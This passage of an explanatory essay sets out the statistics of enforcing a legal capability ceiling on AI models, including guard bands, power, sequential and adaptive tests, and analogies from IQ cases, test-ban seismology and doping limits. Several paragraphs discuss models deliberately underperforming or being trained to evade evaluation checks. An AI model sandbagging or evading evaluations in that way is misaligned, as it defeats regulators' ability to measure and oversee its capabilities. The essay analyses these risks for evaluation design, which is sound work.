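Power depends on how far the model is above the ceiling. An *operating characteristic curve* shows this by plotting the probability of one verdict against the true value. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates one for an inspector who checks 52 items from a large batch and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. The inspector accepts 99.8% of batches with 1% defective items and 11.5% of batches with 12% defective items. The next table shows how the department's chance of proving a violation of the capability ceiling depends on the model's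 true score.

| True success rate | 100 tasks (limit 87) | 1,000 tasks (limit 822) |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 80% (lawful) | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| 82% | 12% | 45% |
| 84% | 25% | 94% |
| 88% | 69% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 88% | Almost 100% |

A larger test hardly changes the risk to a developer whose model is exactly at the ceiling, because the rule keeps that risk just under 5% however many tasks the test has. The extra tasks mostly help the department catch models above the ceiling, but they also protect developers whose models are a little below it.

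A department can work out in advance how many tasks it needs. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the formula for a one-sided test:

n ≥ ((z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the ceiling and p₁ is the true rate that the department wants to be able to detect. For a 5% risk of a false positive, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.842. To detect a model at 84%,

n ≥ ((1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.367) / 0.04)² ≈ 584

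NIST recommends a correction for the fact that scores are whole numbers, which raises the number of tasks from 584 to 609. Writing 584 tasks would take one expert about a year and a half at 4.6 hours per task, the time *MCP-Atlas* needed.

This is more than the 385 tasks given earlier for ruling out 80%, even though that calculation used a stricter error limit. The earlier figure applies when the model *scores* 84%. A model with a *true rate* of 84% scores less than that about half the time, so the department needs extra tasks to allow for low scores due to chance. To detect a model with a true rate of 82% with the same power, it would need about 2,400 tasks.

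Some researchers consider 80% power too low for dangerous capabilities. For studies of how much AI helps people do harm, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power with a 5% false-positive rate, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. This would take about 990 tasks for the invented ceiling and a model at 84%. The paper also says that researchers claiming safety should show that any effect lies within limits set in advance, not just report "no significant difference". A developer whose model must score 72 or less faces this kind of requirement.

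A clean result from a weak test is very little evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) illustrates this with 520 test prompts, none of which produces a harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would pass this test 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would pass 77% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the result didn't help distinguish the two models. Lowering the ratio to 0.05 would take about 6,000 clean prompts.

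The 100-task capability test is about as weak. It fails to prove a violation for 75% of models at 84% and for 95% of models at exactly 80%, a ratio of 0.78. A developer's announcement that its model went through the department's test without a finding should therefore not be very reassuring.

The choice of statistical method also affects power. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits the chance of error without assuming how variable the results are. According to the paper, this caution could force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. On 100 tasks, the inequality gives a margin of 12.2 points, so the department would need a score of at least 93 to prove a breach, and the developer would need at most 67 to prove compliance. A developer whose model has a true success rate of 70% would be able to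 prove compliance only 29% of the time, compared with 70% of the time using the exact binomial calculation. There is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality when each task is scored only as a success or a failure.

### How many close cases there are

Power and the false-positive rate describe what happens to a model with a given true rate. The share of verdicts that are wrong also depends on how many models are close to the ceiling. OIML shows this with a factory that makes electrical resistors, 90% of which meet the specification. The inspector uses a small guard band to avoid shipping bad ones. Out of 100 resistors, only one bad one gets through, but the inspector rejects 16, of which seven are good, so 44% of the rejections are mistakes.

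Mistaken bans could be even more common if AI developers build models right up to the ceiling. Suppose the department tests 100 models at exactly 80% and ten at 84%, using 100 tasks and a limit of 87. It would expect to ban about five of the lawful models and two or three of the prohibited ones, so roughly two-thirds of its bans would be mistakes. With 1,000 tasks, it would ban about four lawful models and nine prohibited ones.

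### Errors that more tasks cannot reduce

These limits and sample sizes deal with *random error*, which raises some scores, lowers others and shrinks as the test gets longer. A *systematic error* pushes the score in the same direction every time, so adding tasks does not reduce it and the confidence interval does not account for it.

Suppose a tight memory limit takes 6 points off the score of a model with a true rate of 84%. The model will score about 78% however long the test is. On 100 tasks, that score leaves the case unresolved. On 10,000 tasks, a developer can prove compliance with a score of about 79.3% or less, so the department would clear a prohibited model.

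Other errors lower the score in the same way. An evaluator may give the model poor instructions or unsuitable tools. The model may also underperform deliberately, for example because its developer trained it to fail such tasks.

Leaked tasks raise the score. If a lawful model with a true rate of 79% had memorized the answers to 25 of the 100 tasks, it would solve those 25 and about 59 of the other 75. Its expected score would be 84, the same as the invented model's.

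Wrong answer keys can lower or raise a score. Suppose five of the 100 tasks have faulty checks. A model that would otherwise score 84% will lose about 4.2 points if those checks reject every solution, because it would have solved most of those tasks, but will gain only 0.8 if they accept every solution. For a model that usually succeeds, checks that reject correct solutions therefore change the score more than checks that accept wrong ones.

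The rules in JCGM 106 assume that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about. In one of OIML's examples, a laboratory checks for such errors by adding a known amount of a steroid to ten clean samples and seeing whether its method gives the right answer. An AI evaluator can test a grader in a similar way, by submitting solutions that experts know to be right or wrong. But evaluators can't check the whole test this way, because no model has a known true success rate.

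Metrologists list each source of error in an *uncertainty budget*, along with any correction to the result and the uncertainty that remains. The invented figures below are in percentage points and apply to the model that scored 84.

| Source of error | Effect on the score | Correction | Remaining standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and run-to-run variance | Either direction | None | 4.0 |
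| Weak prompting and tight memory limits | Lowers it | +2 | 1.5 |
| Leaked tasks | Raises it | −1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer keys | Either direction | +1 | 1.0 |
| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers it | Unknown | Not estimated |

The evaluator could estimate the second line by rerunning some tasks with better prompts and more memory, the third by comparing old tasks with newly written ones, and the fourth by asking experts to check a sample of the grader's decisions. If the errors are independent, their uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

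u = √(4.0² + 1.5² + 1.0² + 1.0²) = 4.5

The corrected score of 86 still would not prove a violation, because the ISO guard band of 1.65u, or 7.4 points, raises the required score to 87.4. With 1,000 tasks and the other sources of uncertainty unchanged, the combined uncertainty would be 2.4 points and the required score 84.0, so 86 would be enough. Even with unlimited tasks, systematic errors would leave a guard band of 3.4 points, so beyond a certain point the department would do better to spend its money on checking answer keys than on writing more tasks.

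A budget also lets the two sides dispute specific items. A developer could accept the score but dispute the 2 points added for weak prompting. To make such disputes possible, *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* proposes that every score come with a certificate, like the one for a calibrated instrument. The certificate would state the model, the software version, the test sample, the confidence interval and the method used to calculate the interval.

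The budget's weakness is that several of its entries are judgments. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) raised a related concern that estimates of the harm an AI system might cause are too unreliable to be the sole basis of a strict decision rule. They advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to evaluate. But even with a capability threshold, the verdict depends on the corrections if they are as large as the gap between the score and the ceiling.

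Deliberate underperformance does not fit into the budget because, unlike the other errors, it has no typical size that an evaluator can try to estimate. A developer who wants to hide a capability can learn where the limit is and then choose how far to lower the score. The experts surveyed by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

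Low scores are less trustworthy than high ones because a model can fail a task it is able to solve, but it can't solve one that is beyond it unless the answer has leaked or the grader is wrong. A score of 90 on new tasks with sound answer keys would therefore be good evidence of a violation, even if the developer was dishonest. A score of 70 would clear the model only if the department had separate evidence that the model was performing at its full ability.

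## Repeated tests and when to stop testing

A limit of 87 keeps the risk of a wrongful ban below 5% for one test of one model. A department enforcing a ceiling would run many tests, because developers save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and later adjust the finished model for different uses.

Suppose the department tests twenty checkpoints, all lawful but right at the ceiling, and each independent test has a 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that all twenty pass is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. This is the worst case. If every checkpoint had a true rate of 76%, the 100-task test would wrongly flag each one only 0.5% of the time, and the chance of at least one false positive would be about 10%.

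A developer gains the opposite advantage if it can retest until one result passes. A model with a true rate of 88% has a 31% chance of scoring below 87 on 100 tasks, and a 67% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Making the developer prove compliance doesn't remove the problem. A model just above the ceiling has a 3.4% chance of scoring 72 or less on one attempt, but over twenty attempts the chance of at least one such score is about 50%.

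### Corrections and their cost

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. With twenty checkpoints, each test is allowed a risk of only 0.25%, which raises the required score from 87 to 91. The total risk is then below 5%, even if the results are related. But the chance of catching a checkpoint with a true success rate of 84% falls from 25% to 3%, and the chance of catching one at 90% falls from 88% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of catching a model at 84%, the department would need about 1,280 tasks per checkpoint instead of 584.

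Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes finds more violations. The strongest result must meet the Bonferroni limit of 5%/20, the next must meet 5%/19, and so on until a result fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of findings that are wrong. Its limit for the k-th strongest of twenty results is k × 0.25%. The weakest result that meets its limit counts as a violation, and so do all stronger results.

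For example, suppose the best three checkpoints score 91, 90 and 90, and the rest score 86 or less. A model at the ceiling has a 0.23% chance of scoring at least 91 and a 0.57% chance of scoring at least 90. Only the first checkpoint would be banned under Bonferroni or Holm, but all three would be banned under Benjamini-Hochberg, because its limit for the third-lowest probability is 0.75%. Benjamini-Hochberg is useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine more closely, but it is harder to defend as a basis for bans, because a low average error rate across all developers doesn't help a developer whose lawful model is banned.

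The correction has to cover every test, including unreported ones. Chandrahas illustrates this with published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 general-knowledge questions. Ranking nine models means comparing 36 pairs. After Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant. Similarly, if a department tested twenty checkpoints and prosecuted over the highest score, the court would need to know about the other nineteen.

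### What a second test can change

The effect of a retest depends on how the law combines its result with the first one. The table compares three rules for combining two tests of 100 fresh tasks each.

| Rule | Chance of banning a model at exactly 80% | Chance of catching a model at 84% | Chance of catching a model at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban if either score is 87 or more | 9% | 44% | 90% |
| Ban only if both scores are 87 or more | 0.2% | 6% | 47% |
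| Add the results and ban at 170 or more out of 200 | 4.3% | 39% | 92% |

Adding the results together is the best of the three methods because it uses all the evidence and keeps the false-positive risk below 5%. Requiring two bad scores as a safeguard for developers would miss more than half of the models at 88%.

Pooling keeps this protection only if the law fixes the number of tasks beforehand. Suppose the department tests in batches of 100, up to 500 tasks, checks the running total against the ordinary 5% limit after each batch, and stops as soon as the total proves a violation. Statisticians call this *peeking*, and it gives a model at exactly 80% about a 13% chance of being banned.

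*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Pocock's correction, which sets the same stricter limit for every look at the data. For five looks, the total must be about 2.12 standard errors above the ceiling instead of 1.645, so the first batch would need a score of 89. With a maximum of 500 tasks, the chance of detecting that a model at 84% exceeds the ceiling would fall from about 74% to roughly 65%.

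In return, the department can stop early when the answer is clear. Arviv and colleagues tried this on the results of 206 models that process both images and text. They dropped a model once they were confident its score was below 60, and stopped testing the others once they knew the score to within 2 points. They used 30% of the full set of questions and dropped 86 models early. But comparing two models less than 1.2 points apart typically took the whole test.

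### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a check after every task. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced it as the sequential probability ratio test. The tester chooses two specific rates, p₀ and p₁, and keeps a running total of how much better the second explains the results than the first. After s successes and f failures, the total is

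L = s × ln(p₁/p₀) + f × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here α is the permitted risk of wrongly choosing p₁, and β is the permitted risk of wrongly choosing p₀. The tester stops and chooses p₁ if L rises to ln((1 − β)/α), stops and chooses p₀ if L falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and continues testing while L is between these values.

For the invented ceiling, the department could choose 76% and 84%, with a 5% risk of error each way. Each success then adds 0.100 to the total, each failure subtracts 0.405, and the boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94. After 84 successes and 16 failures, the total is

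84 × 0.100 − 16 × 0.405 ≈ 1.9

The total is below the upper boundary, so testing continues. Eleven more successes in a row would be enough to conclude that the model exceeds the ceiling. The next table gives the boundaries as numbers of tasks solved.

| Tasks attempted | Stop and choose 84% | Continue | Stop and choose 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 or more | 75 to 86 | 74 or fewer |
| 200 | 167 or more | 155 to 166 | 154 or fewer |
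| 500 | 407 or more | 396 to 406 | 395 or fewer |

If the true rate is 76% or 84%, the sequential test takes between 130 and 140 tasks on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error risks needs about 270. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average when the true rate is one of the two chosen.

The 5% guarantees apply at 76% and 84%, not at the 80% ceiling, so a lawful model at exactly 80% would be banned almost half the time. A legislature that wanted to limit that risk to 5% would have to use 80% and 84% as the two rates. The test would then take about 500 tasks on average, compared with about 990 for a fixed-length test. After 84 successes in 100, the total would be only 0.5, so the invented model would be much further from a ban.

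The order of the tasks can also affect the result. With rates of 76% and 84%, 30 successes in a row at the start would end the test with a ban, so an official could get a lawful model banned by putting the easy tasks first. Eight failures in a row at the start would end the test with a clearance, even if the model failed deliberately. The department should therefore randomize the order and set a minimum number of tasks, although a model could still be cleared by deliberately failing more of them.

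Wald's method can be extended to tests that end unexpectedly. If p₀ is the true rate, the likelihood ratio (e raised to the power L) has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) uses a generalization called an e-value, which also starts at 1 and counts as sufficient evidence at 20. The result remains valid whenever testing stops, even if the evaluator ran out of money.

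### How the nursing examination decides

The NCLEX, the US licensing exam for nurses, has used a similar procedure for years. NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* explains that the computer re-estimates a candidate's ability after every answer and picks a next question that should be neither too easy nor too hard. The test ends once there is 95% certainty that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. In Mountain Measurement's description, questions continue as long as the passing standard lies inside a confidence interval around the ability estimate.

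Some candidates are so close to the standard that they reach the maximum number of questions before the 95% rule decides the result. The computer then drops that rule and passes candidates whose final estimate is at or above the standard. If time runs out first, candidates who have not answered the minimum number of questions fail automatically, and the rest pass or fail on their final estimate. The exam for registered nurses currently has 85 to 150 questions and a five-hour limit, according to the exam-preparation site Open Exam Prep.

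At maximum length, the NCLEX in effect switches to simple acceptance. NCSBN's *Maximum-Length Exam Rule Video Transcript* (2013) defends this by pointing out that the estimate is fairly precise by then, but a candidate whose ability is almost exactly at the standard still has about an even chance of passing. Under NCSBN's *Maximum-Length Exam Rule* (2013), an estimate exactly at the standard was a fail, but the NCLEX now counts it as a pass.

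An AI law could copy this procedure, but it would need its own reason for deciding borderline cases by the final estimate. Nursing regulators must either license an NCLEX candidate or not, and this rule treats wrongly licensing a candidate and wrongly refusing one as equally serious. With the invented 80% ceiling, the same rule would ban a model whose estimated score was 84% when the tasks ran out, without proof that it was above 80%. A legislature could instead use the burden of proof to decide cases that are still unresolved when testing ends.

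### Adaptive tests for AI

AI researchers have adapted the same idea to benchmarks. They calibrate the items on older models, then give a new model whichever item has the most Fisher information at its current estimated ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested this on models at different stages of training in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). On MMLU, it gave less erratic results than random selection and better predicted performance on a related test, with one-fiftieth as many items. On another benchmark, they stopped the test once its estimate was precise enough, which took between about 20 and more than 80 items.

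Their method also avoided mislabeled questions, because these usually do a poor job of distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive sets.

Later work has reported savings of similar size:

| Study | Saving | What the short test reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* | 41 items on average instead of 5,600 on HellaSwag | Ability estimates from the full item bank |
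| Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* | 80% to 99.9% on safety benchmarks where the method worked well enough | Rankings of models |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 97% to 99% on three safety benchmarks, with about ten items each | Full-benchmark scores |

These savings would not carry over to a legal ceiling, because the short tests only had to approximate a score or ranking, while the department has to establish whether a model is above or below the ceiling. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' tests, the advantage over random selection also shrank as the tests got longer, and by 50 items random selection estimated the full score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and concluded that early stopping may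 save little when models are close. The earlier example, in which matching tasks to the ceiling reduced the number needed to about a seventh, is a better guide to the possible saving.

Adaptive tests are also least dependable for the models a ceiling is meant to catch. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a model stronger than its predecessors quickly reaches items that no older model solved, and the method can't estimate their difficulty. Li and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and used it on later ones. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in the ability estimates rose from 0.084 to 0.126.

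### What the law would have to fix in advance

A statute, or the department's published rules, would first have to define which versions of a model count as separate. If every adjusted version gets a fresh test, a developer can retest without limit by training a failed model for another hour and resubmitting it. But a developer that has removed a capability needs a fresh test to prove it. One compromise is to pool the results of related versions unless the developer shows that the new one is substantially different.

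The department can check some of this itself. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers to 500 items from each of 16 online model services, matched them to answers they had stored earlier, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Such a check could reveal that a developer had submitted a different model for the retest, although the researchers don't claim that it would detect a model trained to evade it.

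The rules would also have to set the number of attempts and the total risk of error across them. A 5% limit on that risk means very different things depending on whether it applies to each test, each model or each developer per year. Someone independent of both sides should draw the tasks at random or choose the program that selects them. An adaptive test gives different models different tasks, so Ling and colleagues recommend complete logs of which tasks each model received. A developer would need the log for its model to challenge the result.

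A retest should also address the complaint about the original test. Using new tasks can correct for an unlucky sample, but if the answer key was faulty, the existing attempts only need to be regraded.

Leaks limit how often tests can be repeated, because developers can train on leaked items. Giving each of twenty checkpoints 100 fresh tasks would use up 2,000 tasks, which would take one expert more than four years to write at the rate given earlier. Adaptive selection reduces the number of items each model is given, and Li and colleagues reduced exposure further by choosing at random among the five most informative items. Any two models still shared between 11% and 23% of their items on average. A department that tested every model against the same ceiling would probably see more overlap, because it would keep reusing the items near that difficulty.

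*GIM* (2026), a benchmark with both public and private items, compares scores on the two to check for leaks. A department could do the same with old and new tasks, but small tests would miss most leaks. With 50 tasks of each kind and a model scoring near 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 8 points. If leaked tasks raised the model's score on the old set by 10 points, the department couldn't distinguish that from chance.

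## How other legal limits treat measurement error

Courts, arms inspectors and sports laboratories have enforced numerical limits with imperfect measurements for decades. American death-penalty law relies on a test of mental ability, a Cold War treaty limited explosions that each side had to measure from thousands of kilometers away, and anti-doping laboratories add a margin for measurement error, called a guard band, to a legal threshold. In all three, someone had to decide how to treat a result that was closer to the limit than the size of the measurement error.

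### An IQ of 70

In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Atkins v. Virginia* that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, and left the states to decide how to identify them. Clinicians look for well below average intellectual functioning, difficulty with everyday life (poor "adaptive functioning") and onset in childhood. Most states used IQ tests to measure intellectual functioning. The average score is 100 and the standard deviation is about 15, so a score of 70 is about two standard deviations below average.

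Florida considered other evidence of intellectual disability only if a prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or less. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a 1978 murder, had a score of 71. He had taken nine tests in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80, but the sentencing court had excluded the two below 70. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's rule by five votes to four in *Hall v. Florida* (2014).

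The majority relied on the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is how far a person's score typically falls from the average they would get over many independent sittings. Health, practice, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses all affect a score. The majority allowed 5 points either way, so it read Hall's 71 as a range from 66 to 76. Because the range included 70, Florida had to let him present evidence about his schooling, upbringing and daily life. The majority did not find that Hall was disabled. It also did not change the rules in states with a cut-off of 75, which is in effect a limit of 70 with a guard band of 5 points.

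In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that this changed the burden of proof. States may require a prisoner to show that disability is more likely than not. Alito calculated that, on a test with an SEM of 2, a prisoner who scores 72 has only a 17% chance of having a true IQ of 70 or below, and one who scores 74 has a 2.5% chance. Yet both could continue with their claims if courts used a 95% range. He also pointed out that the SEM of Hall's latest test was 2.16, so 5 points was more than two SEMs.

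The 17% depends on the same kind of starting assumption as the Bayesian intervals described earlier. For someone drawn at random from the population, a score of 72 gives a chance of about 10%, because true IQs just above 72 are more common than those just below. Prisoners who claim a disability are not a random draw, so the real figure could be higher. The objection's larger weakness is that it compares the test for getting a hearing with the test for winning one. Under *Hall*, a prisoner whose range reaches 70 can bring more evidence and still lose. Alito worried that judges would let evidence about daily life make up for scores that were too high, and a later case suggests that they sometimes do.

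### Five scores for one prisoner

Joseph Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had five IQ scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama law required him to prove that he more likely than not had an IQ of 70 or below and serious adaptive problems, both beginning before he was 18. All five scores were above 70, but allowing for measurement error, the 72 could reflect a true IQ as low as 69. After hearing three experts and reviewing Smith's school records and daily life, a federal trial judge called it a close case and found in 2021 that he was intellectually disabled.

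The appeals court agreed. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back because it could not tell whether the appeals court had relied on that single 69 or on all the evidence. SCOTUSblog reports that the appeals court reaffirmed its ruling less than two weeks later, saying it had taken a "holistic" approach. The justices then agreed to decide how courts should combine several scores, but they dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without answering (*Hamm v. Smith*, 2026). The dismissal left the lower ruling in place, so Smith will not be executed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026).

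Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. Alabama had not asked the trial judge to use any particular method of combining the scores, and no expert, including the state's own, had used one. All parties accepted that the Constitution prescribes no formula. Sotomayor also defended the trial judge's approach, since the professional bodies advise clinicians to interpret each score using its error range and other information about the person.

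Alito, joined in most of his dissent by three other justices, argued that Smith had to show that his IQ was 70 or lower and had shown only that it could be. The bottom of a range is less likely to be the true value than the middle. Alito imagined a pupil with twelve annual scores: ten in the 90s or at 100, one in the 80s and one of 71. A court that looked only at the lowest score could not reject that pupil's claim on IQ alone.

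Alito was right about the lowest score, because each extra test adds another chance of a misleading result, as with repeated tests of checkpoints. With an SEM of 3, someone whose true IQ is 78 has about a 5% chance of scoring 73 or less on one test, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five. Using only the highest score, one of the options Alabama mentioned, tends to overestimate IQ for the same reason.

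| Way of combining Smith's scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the range for the lowest score | 69 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |
| Overlap of the five ranges, each 6 points either way | 72 to 78 |
| Composite score | About 72 to 74 |

Alito's preferred method was the composite, which treats several tests as one long test. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, the composite of n scores is

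100 + Σ(xᵢ − 100) / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

Smith's composite score is 73.5 if the correlation between tests is 0.9, and 72.3 if it is 0.8. Both are below his average score, because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. If each test has an SEM of 3 and the errors are independent, the 95% range is 70.8 to 76.3 with a correlation of 0.9, and 69.4 to 75.2 with 0.8. Alito would let a court reject the claim if the range stayed above 70, so even under his rule the verdict could depend on which correlation an expert chose.

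The holistic approach also has a drawback. The lower courts admitted that the result largely depended on which expert the trial judge believed, and Alito predicted that future cases would be battles of experts. Whether and how states may consider several scores remains unresolved 24 years after *Atkins*, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* notes.

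### Measuring an explosion from another continent

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so it had to estimate each yield from seismic waves recorded at stations in other countries.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the two steps. Analysts first measured the amplitude of the earliest waves to arrive, corrected it for distance and averaged the results from many stations to get a magnitude, M. They then converted the magnitude into a yield, q, with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

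M = A + B log q + bias correction

The known explosions were American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits it well. Without the correction, a Soviet test would look much larger than it was. American scientists had known about the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion they set off in Alaska.

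The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, says that officials usually described the uncertainty in yield estimates as a "factor of 2". This meant that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Most seismologists thought that newer methods, which also used other types of wave, would reduce the factor to about 1.5. At the Nevada site, where scientists knew the geology and the yields of past tests, the factor was 1.3.

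The next table shows what these factors would have meant if the United States had used a guard band with a 5% risk of a false accusation.

| Uncertainty factor | 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test | Estimate needed to prove a violation | Chance of catching a 200-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 to 300 | 268 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 100 to 225 | 211 | 40% |
| 1.3 | 115 to 195 | 187 | 69% |

The error was as likely to overstate the size of a test as to understate it, so a country could not rely on it to hide cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore warned against treating the range of uncertainty as a range in which cheating is safe. The Nixon and Ford administrations had taken much the same view and considered an uncertainty of a factor of 2 good enough.

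### "Likely" violations

Soon after the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring center reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately. The center's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the center needed to correct for bias. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. For the Alaskan explosion, half the necessary correction would still have given a yield of about 155 kilotons, almost twice the real figure.

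The Reagan administration went further and formally declared a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found little support for this. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, and all were within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union was complying. If a country tests right at the limit, measurement error will make about half its tests appear to exceed it.

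The strongest evidence was that when analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many of those appeared to break the limit. Van der Vink directed the congressional study and co-wrote the later article, so the two works are not independent. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had also concluded from the statistics that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) likewise blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for geology.

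The Science article *Test ban compliance* gives the other side's main argument, that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough to verify compliance effectively. That concern was reasonable, but it is a different claim from saying that the Soviet Union had cheated. The director of the US arms control agency conflated the two before Congress in June 1988. He said the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, could not yet do so, and therefore called a violation likely. In effect, he required the Soviet Union to prove its innocence to a criminal court's standard, using measurements that the United States made and corrected.

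Better calibration could have settled much of the dispute. The original treaty provided for the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate held off on ratifying partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, which delayed the data that might have eased this concern. Many experts also questioned the value of Soviet-reported yields that nobody else could check. The exchange finally took place in June 1988.

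The Reagan administration preferred to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield, to within a factor of about 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But the method requires foreign technicians at the site and can't detect secret tests. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismic methods could be about as accurate once calibrated, and that CORRTEX could help by measuring the calibration explosions.

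In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch CORRTEX measure an American test. The instruments reportedly gave 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit, but the US government said the test was clearly below it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. All three figures are consistent with a lawful test and ordinary measurement error, so the US government was probably right. But it was asking for an allowance for error that it had not given the Soviet Union.

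The United States and the Soviet Union signed a new verification protocol in June 1990. It let each country measure the other's tests on site when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and use seismic stations on the other's territory. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test a month later, so there were almost no Soviet tests left to measure with the new methods.

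The treaty documents also allowed for honest mistakes, in what diplomats called the "whoops" clause. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, each country was allowed to exceed 150 kilotons slightly by accident once or twice a year. Unlike a guard band, this clause excused a real breach. AI developers have a similar problem, since they may not know how capable a model will be until they have trained it.

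### Salbutamol in an athlete's urine

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) bans many drugs in any amount but sets thresholds for some others. Salbutamol, the drug in common asthma inhalers, is allowed in normal inhaled doses, and its threshold is 1,000 nanograms per milliliter of urine.

Laboratories do not report a violation at 1,001. WADA adds a guard band of 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty that it allows a laboratory to have, which for salbutamol is 100 nanograms. That gives

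1,000 + 1.645 × 100 ≈ 1,165

and WADA rounds this up to a *decision limit* of 1,200. An athlete at exactly 1,000 has about a 2% chance of a reading above 1,200 if the laboratory's uncertainty is at the maximum. An athlete at 1,100, who really is over the threshold, escapes about 84% of the time.

WADA thus gives athletes the benefit of the doubt about the laboratory's measurement, and sets the margin before anyone gives a sample. A laboratory whose uncertainty is too large has to improve its method rather than widen the margin. Above 1,200, though, the burden moves to the athlete. Under WADA's list of prohibited substances, the athlete must then prove that the drug came from normal inhaler use, through a controlled study in which the athlete takes a permitted dose and doctors measure how much is excreted.

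The case of the British cyclist Chris Froome showed an error that the guard band does not cover, which is that a permitted dose can produce a concentration above the limit. A urine sample he gave during the 2017 Tour of Spain contained 2,000 nanograms of salbutamol per millilitre. Correcting for concentrated urine reportedly reduced the figure to 1,429, still above the decision limit. Froome said that he had not exceeded the permitted dose. In July 2018 cycling's governing body closed the case after WADA accepted that the result was not a violation, even though Froome had not done the controlled study. WADA reasoned that no study could recreate his condition after weeks of racing.

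The guard band accounts for laboratory error in measuring the salbutamol in a urine sample, but not for how much the concentration produced by the same dose varies between people and from day to day. That variation matters if the question is how much an athlete inhaled. The confidence interval for an AI score is incomplete in the same way, because it covers only tasks like those in the test.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

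| Limit | Who has to prove what | What happens when the result is within the margin |
|---|---|---|
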